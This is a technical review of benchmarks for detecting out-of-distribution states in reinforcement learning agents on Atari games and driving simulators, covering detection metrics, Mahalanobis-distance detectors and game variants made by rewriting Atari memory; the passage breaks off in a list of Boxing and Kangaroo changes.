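# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for Atari games and autonomous driving simulators

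## What these benchmarks test and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine learning system was trained on. In these benchmarks, the system is an agent that plays a video game or steers a simulated car, and each action affects its next input. Researchers deliberately alter the trained agent's game or driving environment and measure how well a separate procedure, the detector, distinguishes the altered states from ordinary ones. Atari games and driving simulators suit these tests because researchers can produce a snowstorm or a faulty brake on demand, repeat it exactly, and let the car crash without real damage.

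### Agents and their training distributions

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. In the Atari game Pong, it receives an image of the screen and moves its paddle up or down. It gains a point of reward when the ball gets past its opponent's paddle and loses a point when the ball gets past its own. Over many games, training adjusts a neural network so that the actions it chooses earn more reward. The trained network is the agent's policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes.

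The training distribution consists of the states the agent encountered during training, weighted by how often each occurred. It depends on both the game and the agent, whose actions determine which states it reaches. A small change to the environment is enough to produce states outside this distribution. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a 12 by 4 grid from the left half to a target in the right half, then swapped the start and target. The walls and rules stayed the same, but the agent now faced states it had never encountered.

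A simulated car learns in the same way from richer inputs. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) rewarded a car for speed and progress towards a goal, and penalised it for collision damage and for straying onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. The car trained for 10 million simulation steps, roughly 12 days at ten frames a second, in one town and four kinds of weather: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain, and the wet daylight after rain. A second town and soft rain at sunset were outside its training conditions.

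A policy network returns an action for any input of the right size, and the action doesn't indicate whether the input was familiar. Image classifiers have the same problem. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%. A detector is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs so that a human or a more cautious controller can take over.

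### Three platforms

The Arcade Learning Environment gives programs a common way to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) describe an agent that receives a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and typically earns the change in score as its reward. The console produces 60 frames a second, and in their experiments the agent acted on every fifth frame, or 12 times a second. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) documented how far researchers' evaluation methods had diverged, so Atari results from different papers should be compared with care.

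Udacity, an online education company, built its driving simulator to teach students how a network can clone a person's driving, and released the source code in February 2017 (Campus Technology, *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code*, 2017). The simulator runs on the Unity game engine and has two tracks. A person drives in training mode while the simulator records camera images and steering angles, and a network drives in autonomous mode. Networks trained on these recordings learn by imitation, without any reward, but they are still policies with a training distribution.

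CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, is an open-source city simulator built on the Unreal game engine. The first version had two towns, other cars, pedestrians, and 18 combinations of weather and light. The agent controls steering, throttle and brake, and the simulator logs collisions and lane departures. CARLA has since grown, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used version 0.9.15 with six town maps.

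### The four parts of a benchmark

Any benchmark of this kind needs a trained agent, a source of OOD states, a detector fitted on in-distribution data, and a scoring rule. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes all four in its Atari experiments. The agents were policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The OOD states came from random noise, noise designed to mislead the policy, and frames of other Atari games. The detector grouped activations from the policy network's second-to-last layer by action and computed each group's average and spread. It then scored a new state by its distance from the nearest group, relative to that group's spread. The scoring rule set a threshold on that distance and counted correct and false alarms.

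Detectors differ mainly in the signal they turn into an anomaly score. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight of them on a simulated lunar lander, and most of the signals recur in Atari and driving work:

- *Distance or density*: how far a state lies from the bulk of the training data. This weakens when the data have many dimensions or an awkward shape.
- *Reconstruction error*: an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore its input, restores familiar inputs well and strange ones badly. Some autoencoders restore strange inputs well too, and then the signal disappears.
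- *Prediction error*: a world model predicts the next state ŝ from the current state and action, and the score is the squared distance between ŝ and the state that follows.
- *Disagreement*: several networks trained on different samples of the same data make the same prediction, and the score is the variance of their answers.

Experimenters normally fit all of these detectors on ordinary data alone. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) explain in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that developers who knew the unexpected conditions in advance would add them to the driving network's training data.

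### Changes in appearance and changes in behaviour

An observation shift alters what the agent sees, while a dynamics shift alters how the environment responds to its actions. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) created both kinds in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For Pong, they corrupted the screen with noise, blur or coarse pixels without changing the game's dynamics. For Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they changed gravity, the masses, the pole length or the force applied to the cart without corrupting the observations. The changed values ranged from a tenth of normal to ten times normal.

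After a dynamics shift, each observation may look normal on its own even though the sequence is abnormal, so a detector that examines one frame at a time can miss the shift. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested detectors that predict the next observation on seven control tasks. They injected four sensor faults and four physical changes, such as wind or altered gravity. The average AUROC across detectors (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, and from 0.77 to 0.83 for physical changes. The physical changes were therefore harder to detect, and they also tended to reduce the agents' reward more, although the experiment did not match the two kinds of change for strength.

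The two kinds occur together once the agent is running. Camera noise changes the steering, which takes the car to places it never visited in training. A closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions determine what it observes next, captures this effect, but adding noise to a finished recording misses it because the policy never reacts to the noise. Mittag and colleagues therefore add only observation faults to recordings and run action and dynamics faults live.

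Driving researchers use different terms for much the same things. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, treat "anomaly" and "corner case" as synonyms and adopt a scale with five levels (pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario), in order of increasing detection difficulty. Rain or a new city is a domain-level anomaly, and a strange obstacle is an object-level one.

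### The argument for separate tests

Image recognition had standard OOD datasets well before reinforcement learning did, and Sedlmeier and colleagues built their grid because they found no equivalent for reinforcement learning. By 2022 several tests existed, but Müller, Illium and colleagues argued in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most were "traditional AD problems in disguise", where AD means anomaly detection. One of their examples has the same design that Zhang and colleagues used on Atari. In that design, the detector judges each observation separately and uses the agent only to produce feature vectors. A frame from another game differs so much in colour and texture that an ordinary vision model could very likely detect it. Müller, Illium and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to assume an attacker who can edit the agent's observations and compute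 gradients through its network.

They say reinforcement learning differs because trouble can accumulate through the agent's own actions. For example, a robot drives over a shelf that someone has moved, and goods fall off, block its path and damage it. For cars, they mention weakened brakes, people on the road and drivers on the wrong side. In their formal definition, a hidden context c determines which states can occur and how actions lead from one state to the next, and it may change within an episode. The detector has to judge whether the current context is familiar, using a function p that gives every normal context a higher value than every anomalous one. They add that good tests should have ample normal data, anomalies that belong to the environment (such as road workers or an unknown traffic sign), and no reward signal for the detector to use after deployment.

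The criticism is strong against frames swapped in from another game. It is less fair to Danesh and Fern's benchmark, because Müller and colleagues describe only its four sensor faults, and it also includes wind, gravity changes and altered bodies. Simple corruptions are also practical because the experimenter knows exactly when they begin and how strong they are. Müller and colleagues accept that using anomalies specific to one environment makes their own tests less general.

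### Unfamiliar states and failures

Scoring a detector requires labels for the states it should flag. A shift label is 0 before the step t\* at which the experimenter changes the environment, and 1 from t\* on. A failure label depends on what the agent does after each state. For example, SelfOracle, the detector that Stocco and colleagues built for the Udacity simulator, has to raise its alarm within a stretch of frames shortly before the car crashes or leaves the road. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already made the same distinction for classifiers, treating predicting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems.

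One SelfOracle run includes a state that is OOD but harmless. A network trained in sunshine drove successive laps in sun, light rain, sun again, and heavy rain at night. In the light rain, the anomaly score rose moderately and the car drifted from the center of its lane but stayed on the road. In the heavy rain, the score crossed the threshold and the car left the road. A detector that raises no alarm in the light rain is scored as wrong if the labels mark distribution shift, but as correct if they mark failures.

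Agents also commonly fail in familiar states. Bellemare and colleagues trained early learning agents on 55 Atari games and tested them on the same unaltered games. The agents beat simple baselines, such as pressing one button throughout, in only 40 of them. In Tennis, the best policy was in effect to avoid playing. An agent that loses a Tennis rally after 5,000 training episodes is failing in states like those it trained on, so even a perfect OOD detector would not flag them.

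Some benchmarks combine the two labels when choosing their shifts. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first ran the agent in every altered environment, then tested detectors on the versions where it failed. Danesh and Fern instead left out changes that quickly made the agent fall or crash, because such failures are trivial to detect. A detector that reacts only to drastic changes will therefore score better with Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's selection than with Danesh and Fern's.

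### From scores to metrics

Suppose a detector gives three in-distribution states the scores 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD states the scores 3 and 5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD state scores higher than a random in-distribution state. It requires no threshold. Suppose two OOD states score 3 and 5, and three in-distribution states score 1, 2 and 4. The OOD state scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Some scores rise during any episode, which can inflate the AUROC, so Mittag and colleagues compare runs at matching time steps and add a null baseline without any shift.

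To raise alarms, a detector does need a threshold. Place it at 2.5, so that the scores 3, 4 and 5 set it off:

- *Recall*, or the detection rate, is the share of OOD states that raise an alarm: 2 of 2.
- *False positive rate* is the share of in-distribution states that raise one: 1 of 3.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct: 2 of 3.
- *F1* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.80.
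- *Accuracy* is the share of all states the detector classifies correctly: 4 of 5. On a balanced set, with as many OOD as in-distribution states, it equals the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate.

The false positive rate at 95% detection uses a standard rule for setting the threshold, which is lowered until the detector catches 95% of the OOD states. In this example the detector has to catch both, so the rate is again one in three. Image papers sometimes reverse the roles of OOD and familiar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses nearly the same name for the share of OOD images that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

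AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. At the score 5 precision is 1; at the score 3, where the second OOD state comes in, it is 2/3; the average is 0.83. AUPRC differs from AUROC in its response to rarity. If ordinary states become ten times as common, with ten copies of each in-distribution score, the detector has not changed but several of its marks have:

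| Metric | 3 in-distribution, 2 OOD | 30 in-distribution, 2 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| F1 (threshold 2.5) | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy (threshold 2.5) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy with no alarms at all | 0.60 | 0.94 |

In the last row, a detector that never raises an alarm has higher accuracy than one that catches every OOD state, so plain accuracy is misleading when OOD states are rare. AUROC and AUPRC can also differ widely in practice. On one driving network, a version of SelfOracle reached an AUROC of 0.902 but an AUPRC of only 0.354. At one threshold, it correctly flagged 149 of the three-second windows that preceded a failure and wrongly flagged 304 normal ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

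### False alarms per hour and detection delay

A car that makes 15 decisions a second makes 54,000 in an hour, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 540 false alarms, or one every seven seconds. If that hour included one ten-second stretch of unfamiliar road, a detector with 95% recall would flag about 142 of the 150 decisions made there, and only about one alarm in five would be real. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate near 0.002%, and a test with a few thousand in-distribution states is too small to measure a rate that low. Danesh and Fern found false positive rates of around 10% for their detectors and judged that practical use would require an improvement of orders of magnitude.

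The count of 540 treats each alarm as a separate event. In practice, alarms come in runs, and Stocco and colleagues count a run of false alarms as one, reasoning that the first already triggers the recovery procedure. Counting this way would give fewer interruptions, but how many fewer depends on the detector.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the shift and the next alarm. At 15 decisions a second, a delay of 30 steps is two seconds, in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 27 metres. If no alarm follows the shift, Mittag and colleagues use the last step of the episode instead, so the average delay depends partly on episode length. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but raises the number of false alarms. Because a detector that raises an alarm at every step has a delay of zero, a delay is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same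 threshold.

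## Atari: frames from other games, random noise and adversarial noise

Zhang and colleagues presented their Atari experiments as the first detailed study of random and adversarial anomalies in deep reinforcement learning. They posted the preprint in September 2021 and revised it in August 2022. The journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), named the method MDX, added a way of setting the threshold without assuming a particular distribution, and extended the tests to classic control tasks and driving.

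### Six games, three kinds of alteration

The six games are Breakout, Asterix, Space Invaders, Enduro, Fishing Derby and Tutankham. Breakout has a paddle, a ball and a wall of bricks on a black background, Enduro is a car race through changing weather and daylight, and Tutankham is set in a maze. Each agent trains on only one game, so a Breakout screen is in-distribution for the Breakout agent and OOD for the Asterix agent.

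Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel, much as a poor sensor would, and its standard deviation sets its strength. At zero strength, altered frames are identical to ordinary ones, so no detector can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on an even mixture of the two. Detection results for noise therefore mean little without the noise strength.

Adversarial noise uses the policy network's own gradients. For a frame s, the gradient-sign method computes

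s′ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛL),

where L is a loss that grows as the policy becomes less likely to choose its original action, and ∇ₛL gives the effect of each pixel on that loss. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. A linear approximation shows why this is so much more effective than random noise. Atari agents commonly receive a grey screen of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all. If each pixel has an effect of size g, random moves of ±ε mostly cancel, and their total effect is typically around εg√7056 = 84εg. Moves that all push the same way add up to 7,056εg, which is 84 times as much. A change too faint for a person to notice can therefore shift the network's internal activations a long way.

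One kind of alteration replaces the frame an agent should have received with a frame from another game. For example, the Asterix agent might receive a Space Invaders screen. Zhang and colleagues place altered frames of each kind in recorded play, so that half the test frames are altered. Because the test isn't closed-loop, it measures recognition but not detection delay.

### From a screen to an anomaly score

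The detector uses the activations of the policy network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes its choice of action. In the usual Atari network, this layer has 512 units. Principal component analysis reduces their activations to a vector of 50 numbers, f(s), by keeping only the 50 directions in which the activations vary most over the fitting data.

Zhang and colleagues then group the fitting states by the action the policy chose. For each action a, they compute the mean vector μₐ and the covariance matrix Σₐ, which records how much each of the 50 features varies and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new state to that group is

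Dₐ(s) = (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ).

The inverse covariance makes the score measure distance from the mean relative to how much the features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A displacement of 2 from the mean on the first feature adds (2/2)² = 1 to the score, while the same displacement on the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16.

The anomaly score M(s) is the smallest of these distances over all the actions. A state can therefore count as familiar if it resembles the states in which the agent takes one particular action, such as moving left or firing, even if it differs from the average of everything the agent has seen, which may not correspond to any real state.

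To set a threshold, Zhang and colleagues assume that the features in each action group follow a Gaussian distribution. If s belongs to group a, rotating and rescaling the features then turns Dₐ(s) into a sum of 50 squared independent standard normal variables. This sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so its mean is 50 and it exceeds 67.5 only 5% of the time. With the significance level alpha at 0.05, the detector raises an alarm when M(s) is above 67.5.

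### Is the smallest distance chi-squared?

Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that M(s) itself is chi-squared. This is not true in general. The argument works for the distance to the state's own group, Dₐ(s), but M(s) is a minimum over all the groups and can only be equal to that distance or smaller. It follows that

P(M(s) > 67.5) ≤ P(Dₐ(s) > 67.5) = 5%.

If the Gaussian assumption holds and the means and covariances are right, this error can only lower the false positive rate, so the rate is at most 5%. In a one-dimensional example, two groups have standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1, and the threshold is 3.84, the 5% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A state from the group centred on 0 raises an alarm only if it lies more than 1.96 from both means, that is, below −1.96 or above 2.96. The probability of this is about 2.7%, roughly half the nominal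 rate. If the groups are very far apart, the nearest one is nearly always the right one, and the rate approaches 5%.

Using the minimum distance also gives an OOD frame more chances to be mistaken for a familiar one, because it only has to be close to one action's group. Breakout has four such groups and Fishing Derby has eighteen.

The other two conditions are more doubtful. In the usual Atari network, hidden activations are never negative and many are exactly zero, so they suit a Gaussian model poorly, although mixing hundreds of them into 50 components may help. Estimation error is also a problem, because a covariance matrix for 50 features has 1,275 separate entries and some actions are rare. If a group has only 200 fitting states, a new Gaussian state from that group has an average distance of about 68 from it, because the estimated covariance fits chance variation in those 200 states.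 Nearly half of such new states would exceed the threshold of 67.5 unless another group were closer. A rare action can therefore push the false positive rate well above 5%, even when taking the minimum distance across groups lowers it.

### The robust and conformal versions

Unusual states in the fitting data inflate an ordinary covariance, which makes other states look closer to the mean. The robust version of the detector replaces the ordinary mean and covariance with the minimum covariance determinant estimate. This method searches for a subset of at least about half the points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space the data fill, so the search finds the tightest large cluster. The algorithm starts from a random subset, computes every point's distance from it, keeps the closest points as the new subset, and repeats until the subset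 stops changing. It tries many starting subsets and rescales the final covariance to compensate for dropping the outer points.

Suppose a single feature takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in ordinary play and one stray frame adds a value of 30. The mean of all six values is 6.7 and the variance is about 111. A new frame with a value of 12 then has a squared distance of only 0.26 and looks entirely normal. Leaving out the stray value gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, and the same frame has a squared distance of 50. (The rescaling would lower this figure somewhat.)

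Because its fit is tighter, the robust version should catch more OOD frames than the plain one, but it should also raise more false alarms, even when the fitting data is clean. Real play includes rare but legitimate scenes, such as the last few bricks in Breakout, and these may set off alarms later if the estimate leaves them out.

The conformal version drops the chi-squared threshold. In the standard form of conformal inference, the experimenter sets aside n ordinary states not used in the fit, scores them, and uses the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 such states and an alpha of 0.05, that is the 950th smallest score. A new ordinary state is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of the features. It also removes the problem with the minimum, because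 the set-aside scores are minima too.

The guarantee requires the new state and the set-aside states to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive Atari frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one game provide much less information than 999 independent frames, and the set-aside states should come from many separate games. Conformal inference also doesn't change the ranking of the scores, so if foreign frames score lower than ordinary frames, a better threshold can't separate them.

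### How to read the accuracy scores

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their Atari experiments that both the plain and the robust distance are effective. They report accuracy at an alpha of 0.05. With equal numbers of altered and ordinary frames, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false positive rate, so detectors with quite different detection and false positive rates can have the same accuracy.

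At exactly 50% accuracy, the detection rate equals the false positive rate, so an alarm gives no information about whether the frame is foreign. If the detector's false positive rate is at its nominal 5%, it detects only about 5% of the foreign frames.

A detector with 90% accuracy might catch 85% of the foreign frames with 5% false alarms, or all of them with 20% false alarms. So accuracy alone can't show whether the robust version catches more foreign frames but also raises more false alarms. The highest accuracy possible with 5% false alarms is 97.5%.

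Space Invaders frames shown to the Asterix agent are an exception, with an accuracy of only 46% for the robust detector. By the formula, its false positive rate was 8 percentage points higher than its detection rate, so it raised alarms more often on Asterix screens, which the agent had trained on, than on Space Invaders screens. Since a detection rate can't be negative, at least 8% of the ordinary Asterix frames must have set off an alarm. This exceeds the 5% ceiling given by the Gaussian argument, so the assumptions behind the threshold failed in this case. The robust estimate may have excluded legitimate but uncommon Asterix scenes, which would produce this pattern, but the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

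The same arithmetic converts other accuracy figures:

| Accuracy on a balanced test | Detection rate if the false positive rate is 5% | Lowest false positive rate possible |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0% |
| 75% | 55% | 0% |
| 60% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 48% | 1% | 4% |
| 45% | Impossible | 10% |

### Why a policy's features can miss an obvious change

Anyone who knows both games can tell Space Invaders from Asterix at a glance, but the detector uses only 50 numbers derived from a network trained to choose actions in Asterix. That training doesn't reward the network for distinguishing Asterix from other games. Objects from Space Invaders may activate the learned features weakly, or in combinations that happen to fall inside one of the action groups.

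Research on image classifiers suggests that the reduction to 50 dimensions could make this worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied the method that Lee and colleagues had introduced for classifiers in 2018, on which the Atari detector builds. They took a network trained to recognise ten kinds of photographed object and tested whether the distance could separate those photographs from pictures of house numbers. With all 512 feature directions, the AUROC was 0.939. They then split the directions by how much the training data varied along them:

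- The nine directions with the most variance supported a classification accuracy of 94.1%, as good as the full set, but their AUROC for detecting house numbers was only 0.881.
- The other 503 directions supported a classification accuracy of just 20.5%, and their AUROC was 0.941.

Most of the evidence that an input was strange thus came from directions that hardly matter for the network's task. This can happen because familiar inputs barely vary along these directions, so even a small displacement is large relative to the normal spread. Principal component analysis discards these directions first. The same loss may not occur on Atari, because the detector there keeps 50 components rather than nine, and a policy network may differ from a classifier. Running the Atari detector on the discarded components would test this.

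The same experiments raise the question of whether states need to be grouped by action. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a single mean and covariance for the whole training set, ignoring the classes, and the AUROC was again 0.939. On other pairs of image datasets, this simpler version was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Lee and colleagues had used one covariance matrix for all classes, an assumption that Kamoi and Kobayashi consider unrealistic, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate one for every action. Separate matrices describe the data more flexibly, but each is estimated from fewer states. If a single Gaussian works as well for a policy network, the detector could avoid the problem with rare actions.

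### Outliers in the fitting data

Recorded play may contain unnoticed outliers, and even a small share of them can keep the plain detector from flagging similar frames later. Grouping by action can make the problem worse than the overall share suggests. If 100 of 10,000 fitting frames are foreign, and the policy responds to all of them with an action it chose for only 300 ordinary frames, a quarter of that action's group is foreign. The group's mean moves towards the foreign frames, and its covariance stretches to cover them. When a tight cluster makes up a share q of a group, its squared distance from the group's mean, along the direction that separates the cluster from the rest, can't exceed (1 − q)/q, however far away the cluster lies. This limit is 99 for a share of 1% but only 3 for a share of 25%, which is too low to raise an alarm even with a single feature and a threshold of 3.84.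 Because the detector takes the smallest distance over all the actions, one stretched group is enough to let similar frames through.

The minimum covariance determinant is designed for this situation and can exclude the foreign cluster if it is smaller than the portion of the group that the estimate leaves out, which is at most about half. This limit applies to each group separately, so the estimate may still fail at a low overall contamination rate if most of the contaminating frames fall under one rare action.

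Contamination is harder to avoid while an agent is still learning. Zhang and colleagues designed MDX for both online and offline settings. During training, a detector could filter out the states it flags so that they don't shape the policy. But each update to the network changes the features that a given screen produces, so earlier estimates of the means and covariances become outdated. The detector has to be refitted on recent states, and any outlier it has missed can enter the next fit and make similar outliers harder to detect.

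Filtering can also interfere with learning. An agent that clears its first wall in Breakout reaches screens it has never seen. These rare frames are valuable for training, but a distance-based detector can flag them as contamination. A filter that removes them could keep the training data clean but hold the agent back. Detection accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether filtering is worthwhile, because it counts every wrongly discarded frame equally, however much the agent could have learned from it.

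### How far these tests resemble deployment

An Atari agent won't ordinarily receive a screen from another game. The nearest practical equivalent is a serious input fault, such as a cable connected to the wrong camera, and a simple check on the raw image might well catch that. Testing with frames from other games also doesn't show how an agent gradually gets into trouble, which can happen when Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro change the physics of Cartpole and let the agent keep acting.

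Müller and colleagues also object to the noise tests. Noise is easy to simulate, and developers already have reliable ways to train networks to withstand it, so anyone who expects noise can prepare the agent for it instead of detecting it. Müller and colleagues want anomalies complex enough that nobody could have anticipated them. They also point out that this detector needs a network's internal activations, which a robot manufacturer may refuse to reveal.

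Müller and colleagues also describe a tension between generalisation and detection that applies directly to the Atari detector. Developers often train agents to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task, such as the scenery beside a motorway. The better a network does this, the less information about the scenery remains in its features for a detector to use. They leave open whether methods that improve generalisation make detection worse in practice.

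For these reasons, the foreign-frame test is more informative when a detector fails it than when it passes. Passing shows only that the detector can recognise a gross change. If a detector can't distinguish Space Invaders from Asterix, there is little reason to expect it to detect a subtle change in the same agent's environment.

Later research kept the Mahalanobis distance but applied it to other features and tested it on harder anomalies. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues argued that leading detectors miss realistic anomalies that earlier benchmarks neglected, and proposed DEXTER, a detector that treats observations as a time series. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) combined conformal prediction with a model of transitions, so that the score reflects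 how one state leads to the next.

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, used the Mahalanobis distance to decide when a learned controller should hand over to a conventional one in a simulated particle accelerator. Instead of using the policy's features, they trained a separate autoencoder to compress each beam profile into three numbers, and the distance between these grew as one magnet moved out of place. The threshold is meant to be calibrated for each system, and a lower one hands over control sooner. Their evidence is a map of the compressed profiles, which shows the altered beam leaving the familiar region but doesn't establish how often the switch would be wrong.

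*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) compares fifteen detectors on a simplified Breakout with a screen of 10 by 10 cells. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew trained ten agents and altered their play with noise, missing features, an abrupt shift in the observations, and a stuck control that repeats earlier actions. A plain Mahalanobis detector, with one mean and covariance for all states, reached an AUROC of 0.797. The best detector, which models how successive states follow from one another and averages its score over 20 steps, reached 0.909. Removing the agent's actions from that model lowered the figure only to 0.908, so its lead on this game did not depend on them. The Mahalanobis detector used a fixed random projection of the screen, without policy features or action groups, so 0.797 is not a score for MDX.

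## Atari: games with changed rules, objects and colours

A screen from a different game is an extreme anomaly, but Müller and colleagues wanted anomalies that belong to the agent's own environment. These are hard to produce on Atari because the games' source code isn't public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) produces them by overwriting a game's memory while it runs, without changing the program. Each variant changes one part of the game, such as the colour of the cars or the strength of gravity.

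### Rewriting a game's memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold most of what changes during play, including the positions, speeds and colours of objects. HackAtari builds on earlier work that matched bytes, or cells, to objects. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Writing 0 to each of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and writing the same number to each makes the cars drive in columns.

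Writing to some RAM cells has no effect on the game. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the program ignores a value written to cell 50 and replaces it at the next step. HackAtari therefore has to write to cell 21 to change the opponent's behaviour.

An overwrite can also depend on the state of play. In the Lazy Enemy version of Pong, HackAtari compares the ball's position at successive steps to find its direction. While the ball moves towards the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to where it last hit the ball, so the opponent stands still. Other overwrites happen only at the start of an episode, for example to load a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

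Recolouring the cars is an observation shift, and Lazy Enemy is a dynamics shift. Many variants are both. For example, deleting the monkeys from Kangaroo changes the screen and removes a danger. The first release had 50 variants of 16 games. A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 224 variants of more than 33 games.

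### Lower scores on easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran trained agents on 32 variants of 17 games without further training. The agents had learned on the original games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play. The researchers mostly chose variants that should be no harder than the original, so that a lower score would point to a flaw in what the agent had learned. To check this choice, they had 128 people play 15 of the games and one variant of each.

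The table gives scores on the original game, then on the variant. IMPALA is a training method that runs many copies of a game in parallel, and its agents here used a larger network than the others. Agents' scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Variant | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
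| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong, Lazy Enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract a random agent's score from the tested agent's scores on the original and changed games, then express the difference between the two results as a percentage of the original one. A change of −100% means that the agent does no better than random play. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than 50% on 10 of the 15 games that people also played, while people improved on 13 of them.

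The comparison between humans and agents somewhat favours the humans. They always played the variant last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original game, so part of their improvement may come from practice. An example screen from the study also describes the change to the player ("All cars are stopped"), while the agents received no such description.

Some of the zeros also have a simpler explanation than poor adaptation. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo removes the points for punching them, and the remaining rewards are far away. Delfosse and colleagues trained a PPO agent directly on this variant for 10 million frames, and it still scored 0. Their PPO agents also failed to learn Seaquest without enemies, where the only way to score is to rescue six divers.

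Lazy Enemy Pong is better evidence of a flaw. In the 2024 experiments, a PPO agent trained on the original game scored 16.0 there but −12.6 on the variant. An agent trained on the variant scored 18.1, so the variant can be learned. In the original game the opponent follows the ball, so an agent can learn to position its paddle by watching the opponent's. This stops working when the opponent stands still.

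The effect of a change also depends on the agent's input. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) blanked out everything on the screen except the objects. Their agent scored 20 in Lazy Enemy Pong, compared with about −4 for an agent that received the full screen. Agents with masked inputs generally performed well with new colours, but changes to the game's logic still reduced their performance.

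An unfamiliar state can help one agent and harm another. In the shooting game StarGunner, freezing the flying enemies raised IMPALA's score from about 167,000 to 878,000 and cut PPO's from about 29,000 to 4,000. The two agents would therefore get the same shift label but different failure labels.

### From variants to a detection test

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used variants of this kind to test detectors, and ran the same detectors on simulated robots and grid worlds. On Atari they trained an agent on each of four games, then changed the game partway through an episode. The policy stayed frozen, so the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Each game had three changes:

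- *Boxing*: one of the agent's arms stops working, the two boxers swap places on the screen, or both boxers look the same.
- *Kangaroo*: the kangaroo suddenly appears on a different floor, the game switches to its hardest setting, or the monkeys disappear.
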